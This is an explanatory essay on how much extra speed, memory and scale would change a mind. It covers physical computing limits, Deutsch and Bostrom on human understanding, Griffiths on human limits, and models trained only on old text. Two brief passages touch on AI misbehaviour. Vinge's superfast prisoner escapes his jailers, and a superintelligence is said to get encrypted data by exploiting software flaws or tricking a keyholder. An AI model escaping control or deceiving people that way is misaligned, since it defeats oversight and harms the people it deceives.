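Chatbot providers have had little reason to offer each user the highest possible speed, because people can't read that fast. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the usual target for interactive services as 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second. Current speeds therefore partly reflect what human customers can use, and may understate what the hardware allows. Patel and Singh report that a system built by the company Groq writes about 300 tokens a second for each user with a 70-billion-parameter model. The system uses 576 chips in nine racks and holds all the parameters in fast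 memory on the chips themselves. Higher speeds are useful when programs read the output, because the delay for each token adds up over thousands of tokens.

### How large a fast mind can be

If signals travel at the speed of light, a system with a ten-millisecond round trip can be about 1,500 kilometres across. Bostrom gives a smaller figure for electronics, 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is 1,050 kilometres across, which implies signals at about 70 per cent of light speed, as in an ordinary cable.

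A mind of that size would have the same internal delay as a brain 60 centimetres wide, so it would not be quick at any thought that involved all its parts. To work 10,000 times as fast, it would need a round trip of one microsecond, which at the same signal speed limits it to about 105 metres across. At ten million times as fast, the limit is about 10 centimetres, which is smaller than a human brain. A machine can use light's greater speed to be larger or to think faster, but any gain in one reduces the other.

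Most of the delay between chips still comes from switches and from waiting for the slowest chip, both of which engineers can improve, rather than from distance. In 1.5 microseconds, the time that Davies and colleagues allow for an exchange in a large group, a signal in a cable could travel about 315 metres, much further than the distance between neighbouring racks.

### The most computing that physics allows

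Genewein and colleagues name Landauer's principle and Bremermann's limit among the constraints on any superintelligence but give no numbers for them. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every floating-point operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more operations than that. This is how Carlsmith uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit.

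Current chips use far more energy than this minimum. A chip that draws a kilowatt and does 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules on each, roughly 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. An operation erases many bits in practice, so the room for improvement is smaller than that ratio. But Landauer's principle applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory use even less energy, though nobody has built a practical one.

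The *Margolus–Levitin theorem* limits speed instead of energy use. A system with average energy E above its minimum can pass through at most

4E/h

fully distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant. An electron that crosses one volt, about the voltage inside a chip, gains 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. With that much energy, a component could change state about 10¹⁵ times a second, half a million times as often as a 2 GHz processor ticks.

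*Bremermann's limit* comes from similar reasoning about all the energy in a piece of matter. A mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram. The limit for a computer with the mass of a brain is then 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, about 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. Like the Bekenstein bound on memory, this figure includes energy that no ordinary chip could use.

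Signal delay would limit even such a computer. Light takes about 0.45 nanoseconds to cross a sphere the size of a brain, so a calculation in which every step depends on results from the opposite side could take only about two billion steps a second. Most of the 10⁵⁰ operations would therefore have to run in parallel.

### Energy per thought

The brain uses about 20 per cent of the calories a resting body burns, according to Scientific American, which works out to roughly 20 watts. One large AI chip uses about fifty times as much power, but the energy used per token is much closer. Patel and Singh give 1 to 3 joules per token for the Groq system. The brain of a person narrating at 3.6 tokens a second uses between 5 and 6 joules per token, though that energy also supports seeing, listening and keeping the body upright.

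A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers can easily lose this energy advantage. At 2 joules each, 10,000 tokens take 20,000 joules, enough to run a brain for about 17 minutes. A person who could answer the same question in five minutes would use less energy.

Whether a brain or a chip uses less energy per operation depends on how much computation the brain does. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain is about 20 times as efficient as the one-kilowatt chip. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the brain is about 2,000 times as efficient. At the bottom, the chip is four or five times as efficient as the brain.

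Brains and chips both use much of their energy to move information. Communication accounts for 80 per cent of the energy used in the human cortex. Using representative figures for an older generation of chips, Patel and Singh report that fetching 64 bits from separate memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on data already at hand. A brain avoids much of this energy use because the synapses that store its memories also do its calculations. Some engineers are trying to copy that arrangement by building arithmetic units into memory chips, which Patel and Singh consider the most promising near-term way to ease the memory bottleneck.

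## Whether more speed and memory would make a different kind of mind

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks people could in principle understand anything that a mind with all the speed and memory it could use would understand. Bostrom thinks a mind could be better than ours in quality as well as faster. They disagree less than they seem to, because Deutsch is talking about what people could do without limits on time or equipment, while Bostrom is mostly talking about what a system can do as it stands.

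### Deutsch's argument

In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Deutsch divides his case into a part about hardware and a part about software. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and a human brain is a universal computer.
2. People are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can explain.
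3. People can use tools to add as much speed and memory as any other mind has.
4. So no mind can understand something that people in principle cannot.

The premise about computers is the safest. A universal computer needs only very simple parts. Engineers can build a processor from a single operation that takes two bits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch extends universality to physics, arguing that a program can imitate whatever a physical object does, in as much detail as anyone wants. Brains are physical objects, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

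The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes Deutsch's answer from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

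Rees could reply that some other species might have brain parts that people lack. Deutsch told Patel that any such part must be a computer, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job. For example, someone born without the part of the brain needed for love could feel love once they had the device.

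Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. If he is right, universal hardware doesn't explain why people do physics and apes don't, so the argument depends on the premise that people are universal explainers.

Patel asked what could show whether all interesting problems are solvable. Deutsch answered that their solvability is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute. He believes it because he considers claims of human limits bad explanations, since people could make the same claim about anything. Someone who says that simulating a brain is impossible, without saying why, has no better case than someone who says that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago. Deutsch also thinks physicists could understand a law of physics despite proven mathematical limits. If the law contained a function that nobody could compute,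 they could call it f(x) and study its properties, though they would lose some predictions.

This is a fair rule for debate, since anyone who asserts a limit should give a reason, but it is weak evidence that no limit exists. A mind with a blind spot would probably be unable to explain it, so people might lack a good account of their own limits whether or not they had any.

### Computing and explaining

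Deutsch's critics object that a computer can be universal without being able to explain anything. A new laptop is universal, but it can't explain anything until someone installs the right program. Universality guarantees that the laptop can run that program but doesn't help anyone find it.

Deutsch would agree, which is why his argument needs a claim about software. He thinks people have a program for creating explanations and other animals don't. His book uses number systems to show how a system can go from limited to unlimited. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, while ten digits and a rule about their positions can express any whole number. Deutsch thinks human creativity made a similar jump. Number systems show that such jumps can happen, but not that people have made one. Also, almost all the whole numbers that ten digits can express are too long for anyone to write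 down.

Patel also objected that cats show a limited form of creativity. A cat may climb onto a counter and jump at a door handle without ever having seen another cat do it, which he sees as a guess followed by a test. If cats' creativity has limits, he argued, people's could too, though higher ones. Deutsch thinks the cat's genes supply an elaborate program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings. He says a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself, because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse in order to get out.

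The dog is a questionable example, since dogs can learn to walk away from food to get around a fence. But the question about animals is useful because evidence can help answer it. If creativity comes in degrees, people may be partway up a scale, but if it is all or nothing, Deutsch's case is much stronger.

### Following a program by hand

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for answering notes written in Chinese. If the rules are good enough, the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, although the man understands none of the notes. Similarly, a person could work through a superior mind's program with a pencil and produce all its answers without understanding any of them.

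The closest Deutsch comes to a reply is that people can make the extra speed and memory part of their own thinking. This reply suits Einstein and his pencil, because he could understand what he had written and reason further with it. It works less well when an idea can't be condensed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy of the proof, but nobody holds all the cases in mind.

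Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers what would happen if people kept adding to their brains. The biological part has a fixed capacity, so nearly all the growth would be in the artificial part, and eventually the biological part would be superfluous. A person could then understand whatever a machine understands, but mostly by becoming a machine. Deutsch can accept this, since he thinks AI systems capable of explanation would have the same range of thought as people. Hutter's scenario doesn't show what people can understand with the brains they have.

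### Differences among people

Patel doubts that every healthy person is a universal explainer, because then any of them could in principle have invented quantum computing. He cites a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level, unable to do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence.

Deutsch accepts that severe brain damage can leave someone without the necessary hardware, but says this can't be true of a quarter of the population. For most of them, he thinks the obstacle is software, which includes what they already know and what they want to learn. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate, and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

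Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some unnoticed trait, perhaps an aspect of their appearance, that affects how adults treat them as small children. This is possible, but nobody has identified such a trait, and it would need to have similar effects in very different families. Inherited differences in ability are a simpler explanation.

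Even if Patel is right about inheritance, people could still be universal explainers. Inherited differences might affect only how quickly someone learns. A very slow learner might then be capable of understanding quantum computing but need two hundred years of lessons, which is longer than anyone lives.

### What "in principle" leaves out

Deutsch concedes that many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he distinguishes a lack of time and memory from a lack of computational capacity, and counts only the second as a limit on the kinds of thought a mind can have. By this standard, a computer fails to simulate the whole universe only because it would run out of time and memory. If the universe turns out to allow only a finite amount of computing, he says, people can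 still choose what to use it for.

A person could in principle do a language model's calculations by hand, but not within a lifetime. A model with 100 billion active parameters does about 200 billion operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second without a break would need over 6,000 years to produce that token, and about three million years to produce an answer of 500 tokens.

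A million people could produce a token in a little over two days if they divided the work perfectly and never slept. A model often writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, which takes about two minutes at 80 tokens a second. The same million people would need 63 years. Eight billion people could do it in about three days, but only if nobody made a mistake or had to wait for anyone else's result.

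Deutsch's distinction makes sense in the theory of computation, where researchers ask what a machine could do with unlimited time, but it is much less useful for predicting how people would fare against a superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. The prisoner escapes even if the jailers would have come up with the same plan given as many years of thought.

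### The dog and the face

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight, though he thought it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. Deutsch could accept both points, since he thinks that dogs lack the right program and that rewiring could install a human one even in an ape. The example suggests that speed can't make up for a missing program, but it doesn't settle whether people are missing one too.

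Hutter notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and sees no good argument that people are near the top of the scale. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, also uses dogs, but to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He says that a faster dog still won't play chess, and that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which faster processing may not replace. He still expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

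*Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that differences among people can also help us picture a difference in quality. A person with face blindness may see and reason well, yet not recognise their own sister until she speaks. They can often identify her from her hair, clothes and walk, but more slowly and less reliably. A machine might similarly recognise at once something that people have to work out or miss.

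This is a difference in direct reach, or what a mind can do as it stands. A face-blind programmer could still write software that recognises faces, so face recognition is within the programmer's indirect reach. Bostrom claims that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach. Deutsch in effect extends this claim to people, since we could build whatever tools we need. Deutsch could be right about indirect reach even if Bostrom is right that a machine's direct reach might far exceed ours. Direct reach usually matters more in an emergency or a contest, because there may be no time to build the tool.

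### A world that speeds up

Hutter imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software. If the computer runs everything in that world faster, including their thoughts, they notice no change inside it. If they can see the physical world outside, it appears to slow down, and people there look "slower (but not dumber)". By their own clocks, the inhabitants are no more intelligent than before.

Speed makes a difference when the thinker speeds up and the surroundings don't. A chess player who gets an hour for a move instead of a minute will usually choose a better one. But a faster thinker also does much more thinking per observation, and Hutter suspects there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with little information. If the surroundings speed up instead, the thinker gets more information for each decision but less time to consider it.

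Hutter also asks whether outsiders could record such a world and understand it in slow motion. He thinks they could if intelligence has an upper limit and people are close to it, because the inhabitants would then differ from the outsiders only in speed and information. Some games have such a limit. In noughts and crosses, for example, perfect play is easy to learn and extra speed cannot improve on it. But Hutter thinks it unlikely that people are close to the limit in general.

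If a mind differs from a human one only in speed, a patient person should be able to follow a recording of its reasoning played in slow motion. If people still can't follow it after years of study, the difference is probably not just speed.

### What a million times more speed buys

How much a faster mind gains depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. The table shows what a millionfold increase in speed allows in the same time.

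| How the work grows | Example | Gain from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | Reading a list of names | A list a million times as long |
| With the square of size | Comparing every name with every other | A list 1,000 times as long |
| With the cube of size | Solving simultaneous equations by the usual method | 100 times as many equations |
| Doubles with each added element | Trying every setting of a row of on-off switches | About 20 more switches |
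| With the number of possible orders | Trying every route through a set of towns | 17 towns instead of 12 |

A millionfold advantage in speed helps surprisingly little with the switches and the routes. If a person can manage 40 switches, a mind a million times faster that uses the same method can manage about 60.

A better method can help more than extra speed. Suppose someone has 40 weights and wants to know whether any selection of them weighs exactly one kilogram. Trying every selection means checking about a trillion totals. They could instead divide the weights into two groups of 20, list the million or so possible totals for each group, and look for a total from each list that together make one kilogram. This requires calculating about two million totals, half a million times fewer, plus some work to sort and search the lists. With 80 weights, the same method reduces the number of totals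 by a factor of about 500 billion.

The method needs enough memory to store a million totals, so here extra memory substitutes for extra speed. But a mind with plenty of both would gain little if it never thought of dividing the weights. Genewein and colleagues argue similarly that, in AI, adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. For example, a program might use rules of thumb to ignore unpromising options, or estimate the value of a position without playing the game to the end.

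This is a good reason not to equate quality with speed. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate, because a fast mind has more time to think of a better method. Hutter raises the related question of whether one program is more intelligent than another if it always gives the same answers but faster.

### When a good answer is enough

The travelling salesman problem is one of a large family of problems called *NP-hard*. No known method solves every case of any of these problems without the work growing impractically fast as the problem gets larger. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Walsh argues that even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough to solve some problems.

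But this kind of hardness applies to a method that must find the best answer in every possible case. A delivery company needs only a good route through its own towns. There is a simple way to find a route that is never more than twice as long as the best one:

1. Find the shortest network of straight roads that connects all the towns. It is shorter than the best round trip, because removing one leg of the round trip would leave a network that still connects every town.
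2. Travel along every road in the network once in each direction. This visits every town, and the distance is less than twice that of the best round trip.
3. Go straight past any town already visited, which can only shorten the journey.

The work grows roughly with the square of the number of towns, so a computer can do this quickly for thousands of them. A cleverer method guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. Real cases are often easier than the worst case. In 2006, researchers found a route through 85,900 points in the layout of a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter.

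Walsh accepts that AI often gets round worst-case hardness like this, but warns that approximations have limits too. In one kind of puzzle, each condition names three switches and a desired position for each, and is met if at least one of them is in its desired position. Setting the switches by tossing coins breaks a condition only when all three are wrong, which happens one time in eight, so on average it meets seven eighths of the conditions. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing noticeably more than seven eighths is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can be met at once.

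Researchers could still be wrong about how hard the worst cases are. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the work needed to solve this switch puzzle exactly must grow exponentially with the number of switches in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI systems produced in 2026. If one of these is correct, the work grows more slowly than most researchers thought, though it might still grow too fast for large puzzles to be solved exactly.

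For some problems, a nearly correct answer is useless. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a guess with one wrong bit usually reveals nothing. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A superintelligence that wanted to read an encrypted message would do better to look for a mistake in the software or trick someone who had the key.

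### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Genewein and colleagues describe a route to superintelligence that does not require any single mind to think better than a person. They say that if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran orders of magnitude faster than a person, it would be hard to deny that the result was superintelligence.

Their definition supports this. It requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and to do so at least ten times as fast. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of work. A million copies, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would do as much in about a day. This assumes the copies can divide up the work and never have to wait for an experiment.

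Human history gives some reason for doubt. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant argues that the world has perhaps a thousand times as many composers as in Mozart's day, but not a thousand Mozarts. The same participant reports that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way people organise science. Another participant replies that the easy discoveries are gone. After they published one simple experiment on graphene, each later one had to be far more complicated. Fast copies of a mind might avoid some organisational problems, but the remaining discoveries would be just as hard.

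Copies may also share blind spots. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred copies will succeed, and with a thousand copies success is almost certain. If they all fail for the same reason, a billion copies do no better than one. The group also has to recognise the right answer when one copy finds it. According to Genewein and colleagues, current groups of AI systems often gain efficiency from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, and researchers don't yet know how much a group of near-identical models can achieve beyond that.

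The report expresses less confidence that scale would be enough for a single system. Running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. Larger models often perform predictably better, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this will continue as far as superintelligence or whether progress will require a different design. They also note that some new abilities may only seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers measure performance.

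Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it is 50 per cent accurate on each step, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A researcher who measures only completed tasks therefore sees an ability appear almost suddenly, even though accuracy on each step has improved steadily. The model may not have learned any new kind of step, but users can now give it the whole task, which they could not rely on it to do before.

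## Whether limits are part of what makes people intelligent

Deutsch and Bostrom both treat human limits as handicaps, though they disagree about whether tools can make up for them. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, argues that these limits also explain much of what is distinctive about human thought. He points out that people have little time to learn, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. He thinks rapid learning, the habit of breaking problems into parts, and language and culture are all ways of coping with these limits.

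If he is right, a machine without these limits may think in a different style, but not necessarily a worse one. Researchers have used neural networks to test the much bolder claim that limits make a learner better.

### Limited time and fast learning

People have to learn to recognise a tiger without seeing thousands of examples, because they would not live long enough to see that many. Even a person who lives a long life has less than a million hours to learn everything they know. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates with more than 5,000 years of non-stop speech, counting each token as a word. At three quarters of a word per token, it would be about 3,800 years.

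A learner with little data needs a strong *inductive bias*, meaning anything other than the data that leads it to favor one conclusion over another. A gazelle can run soon after birth with hardly any practice because evolution has supplied most of what it needs to run. Griffiths compares evolution to the long training a model receives before anyone uses it.

A technique called metalearning imitates this arrangement. In one version, a network starts with parameters θ and gets a single short lesson on each of many tasks. The lesson on task t changes its parameters to

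φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ),

where Lₜ is the error on that task, ∇Lₜ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. An outer loop then adjusts θ to make the total of the errors after the lessons, Lₜ(φₜ), as small as possible. The result is a starting point from which a short lesson goes a long way, even if the network is bad at every task beforehand. Human babies are a bit like this. If lessons could be as long as anyone wanted, the starting point would matter much less.

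A limited lifespan also affects how long exploring is worthwhile. A visitor on their last evening in a town should go back to the restaurant they liked, while someone who has just moved there should keep trying new ones. Griffiths mentions this as a possible reason people explore more in childhood. A machine with no fixed lifespan would have reason to explore for longer.

### Limited computation and the Rubik's cube

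With enough computing power, a mind could plan all the way to the end of a problem and would not need subgoals. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but he says these shortest solutions have so little structure that they fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side.

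A table with one byte for each arrangement of the cube would fill about 43 million terabytes. Two hundred sequences of ten moves, with the patterns for recognizing when to use them, would take up a few kilobytes. People accept two and a half times as many moves in exchange for storing about ten million billion times less.

Computers don't use the full table either. Programs find short solutions by using much smaller tables to guide a search. A well-known program by Herbert Kociemba starts with a subgoal, getting the cube into a state that a restricted set of moves can solve, and then solves it from there. So Griffiths seems right that subgoals are a response to limited computation, but every real machine has limited computation too. People may just be less able to recognise a machine's subgoals. He notes that Go experts found some moves by AI systems alien because they could not see what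 the moves were for. The programs chose them for a small expected advantage many moves later.

Griffiths also uses limited computation to explain some human mistakes. Thinking takes time, so a sensible person should choose the way of thinking, c, that maximises

(expected value of the action it leads to) − cost(c).

In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) applies this to Russian roulette. Suppose you decide whether to play by imagining spins of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. If you imagine outcomes as often as they really happen, you need 38 spins to be 99.9 per cent sure of including the bullet (Griffiths says about 51). It is quicker to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much it matters. If dying matters a thousand times as much as winning, the bullet comes up in 99.5 per cent of imagined spins, and you refuse almost at once.

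People who think this way should overestimate the risk of rare disasters such as plane crashes and shark attacks, and people do. A mind that could draw a million samples would not need the bias. The theory is easy to apply too widely, because anyone who can choose how much effort each thought takes can make many mistakes look sensible. When someone asked Griffiths why people eat too much sugar, he said he doesn't claim to explain all poor decisions in this way.

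### Limited communication and culture

People can't pass their memories to their children, so they teach, write things down and divide work. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant book available.

Griffiths compares the growth of culture to an algorithm called the particle filter. Suppose half the farmers in a valley think April is the best month for sowing and half think May is. This year's harvests are three times as likely if April is best. If young farmers choose teachers in proportion to how well each teacher's belief predicted the harvests, three quarters of the next generation will favour April. A single undecided person who applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would become 75 per cent confident in April. After another such year,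 both figures would be 90 per cent. The farmers as a group weigh the evidence correctly, although each holds only one belief and none does the calculation. But choosing good teachers won't help if June is best and no farmer has thought of it.

Limited communication may also have shaped language. A child would have to learn 100 words if every combination of ten colours and ten shapes had its own word, but only 20 if each colour and each shape had one. Those 20 words would also let the child name combinations nobody has mentioned before. Languages that people can learn from a few examples are more likely to survive being passed on.

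Griffiths expected that AI systems able to copy data directly might do without language and teaching, but language models use language because they learned from what people wrote. They also often divide a problem into parts when they write out their working. A system can evidently pick up habits that came from human limits without having those limits.

### Computation per bit

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at Cambridge, uses the *embodiment factor* to measure how cut off a mind is. It is the amount of computation the mind does each second divided by the number of bits it can communicate in that time. If a person's brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate, and communicates ten bits a second, it does about 10¹⁴ operations for every bit. A large AI chip with a 400-gigabit network link does fewer than 6,000 operations per bit. Lawrence's estimates have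 varied, but they also give people an embodiment factor many orders of magnitude higher than that of machines.

Lawrence argues that such a narrow channel forces people to use abstractions and to infer what is in other people's minds. When a parent near a hot stove says "careful", the child has to work out what the danger is and what to do about it. The parent can rely on the child to do this because they know roughly what the child knows. Two machines could instead exchange their full sensor readings.

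But the ratio depends a lot on the channel. At four bits per token, a language model with 100 billion active parameters does about 50 billion operations per bit. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the ratio rises to about a trillion operations per bit of the answer. When a model talks to a person, its ratio is within a factor of about 100 of the person's.

A high ratio of computation to output does not guarantee abstraction. A computer that calculates for a year and then prints "yes" has a far higher ratio than any person, but it may not have formed a single abstract concept. A narrow channel helps produce abstraction when the receiver has to reconstruct a lot from a little. Engineers use this when they train one network to compress a picture into a few numbers and another to redraw the picture from them. If the pictures differ only in the angle of a mug on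 a turntable, one number is enough, but the network may encode the angle in a way that no person would recognise as an angle.

### Whether a small memory helps a learner

Adults outperform young children at most mental tasks, yet people who start learning a language as children usually end up speaking it better than those who start as adults. In 1990, the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that this is partly because children remember less, an idea known as "less is more". An adult may store a phrase whole, while a child who remembers only fragments is more likely to notice what each one means. For a phrase with six parts and six elements of meaning, there are 63 × 63, or nearly 4,000, ways to match a group of parts with a group of meanings. A learner who retains only two of each has nine to consider. But children also differ from adults in their brains, their hours of practice and how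 well established their first language is, so their success doesn't prove that a small memory is the cause.

Jeffrey Elman tested the idea on a neural network in 1993. The network read sentences one word at a time and tried to predict the next word. Some sentences had clauses inside them, as in "the dogs that the boy sees bark", where "bark" has to agree with "dogs", not "boy". The network failed when it trained on the full set of sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman first wiped its memory every three or four words and then gradually lengthened the interval.

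In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the experiment, but their networks learned at least as well with full memory from the start. The advantage of full memory grew when the sentences were more realistic, with verbs that suited only certain nouns. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed because its initial parameters were too close to zero. They also argued that such networks naturally learn links between nearby words before distant ones, so restricting memory adds little.

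Modern language models don't have this tendency built in, since they can access any earlier word equally easily. In 2025, Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron gave small models a memory that faded with distance and trained them on about as much text as a child might encounter. These models predicted text better and scored higher on grammar tests than the same models without fading memory. But they were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, which is unexpected if fading memory makes a model more like a human. Masato Mita and colleagues reported the same year that restricting a model's memory early in training and then relaxing the restriction also improved grammar, and did so more than a fixed restriction.

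These results are easier to reconcile if a fading memory works as an inductive bias. Nearby words usually matter most, and a learner with little text benefits from having this assumption built in, while a model trained on trillions of tokens can learn it from the data.

### Learning from a child's share of text

Since 2023, researchers have run an annual competition called BabyLM, in which entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. A model trained on ten trillion tokens gets about 75,000 times as much text. The best model in the first year outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, mostly on tests of grammar and language understanding.

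The competition's results give mixed support to the idea of starting small. Many teams presented easy material before harder material, but most gained little from it. Some did well using shorter stretches of text. The winning entry in 2024 combined predicting the next word with filling in missing ones. No model trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own, so the results don't support the idea that vision is what gives children their advantage.

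The winning models did not learn under a child's conditions. Some went through the same text hundreds of times, and in 2024 the entries that used more computing power tended to score higher. Extra computation was making up for missing data, an exchange that Griffiths says people can't make. Still, BabyLM shows that a learner can pick up much of a language's grammar without thousands of years of speech. But no bias can supply facts that are missing from the text, such as the capital of a country it never mentions.

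### The abstraction barrier

Models trained on people's writing also learn people's concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible *abstraction barrier* that would let such systems recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. The systems' superiority over people would then come only from speed and memory. They credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner.

They imagine a modern model trained on the usual number of tokens, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They add that current models learned the concepts of "force" and "causality" from text by people who had discovered them.

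They are probably right about the model, but nobody alive in 1650 could have done it either. General relativity came 228 years after Newton's *Principia*, and many people and new instruments contributed to it. A fairer test would be whether a model can take the next step from what was known at the time, as some person did.

The philosophical argument behind the barrier doesn't settle this. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation is a way of describing a physical process, and that only an agent with experiences can divide continuous physical quantities into meaningful symbols. He concludes that a program can simulate consciousness but can't produce it. Even if that is true, a program without experiences could sort stars by colour and brightness and find a group that no astronomer had noticed, which would give astronomers a new concept.

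In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues, without appealing to consciousness, that a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's axioms but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them. Deduction applies a known rule, and induction infers a rule from many examples. Einstein had too few observations for induction, so Zahavy thinks he needed *abduction*, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Zahavy suggests that models might learn abduction from simulated physical worlds.

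"Structurally incapable" seems too strong. When a program crashes, language models routinely suggest a cause nobody has told them about, which is a modest kind of abduction. Proposing that gravity is the curvature of space and time is much harder, but Zahavy doesn't show at what point between the two a model must fail. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding something new within an existing set of ideas, such as an unexpected move in Go, and creating a new set of ideas. They consider most of AI's achievements so far to be of the first kind.

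### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what was known in 1911 could discover general relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes how this might work. Developers would leave the theory out of the training data, give the model earlier observations and some consistency requirements, and see whether it invents principles like Einstein's.

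*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that asking a current model to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Developers have to train a new model on old text instead, and several have done so.

One of the largest models trained on old text is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether such models could learn from a few examples to write programs in Python, a language invented decades later. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models did far worse than equivalents trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places forward,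 and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model with 100 attempts could also make the right one-character change by luck.

Poor data limits these models. In controlled tests, text transcribed by older scanning software was only 30 per cent as useful for training as human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70 per cent. Later facts also enter the training data through modern introductions and wrongly dated documents, and talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. If such a model produced the theory of relativity, its developers would first have to make sure the theory wasn't in its training data.

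Checking whether a model's training data are clean is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how surprising each of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 is to a model, and tests whether the model can answer a question about it. A model may fail to recall an event that was in its training data, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the data were clean.

Another model, GPT-1900, has had extra training on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model has to work out why its physics fails to explain them. This training gives it a large hint, because someone who knows what physicists later discovered chose the observations. Physicists in 1900 had to figure out which of many puzzles mattered. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*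 acknowledges that the standard version was also trained on some later text, and the developer has trained a separate version without it.

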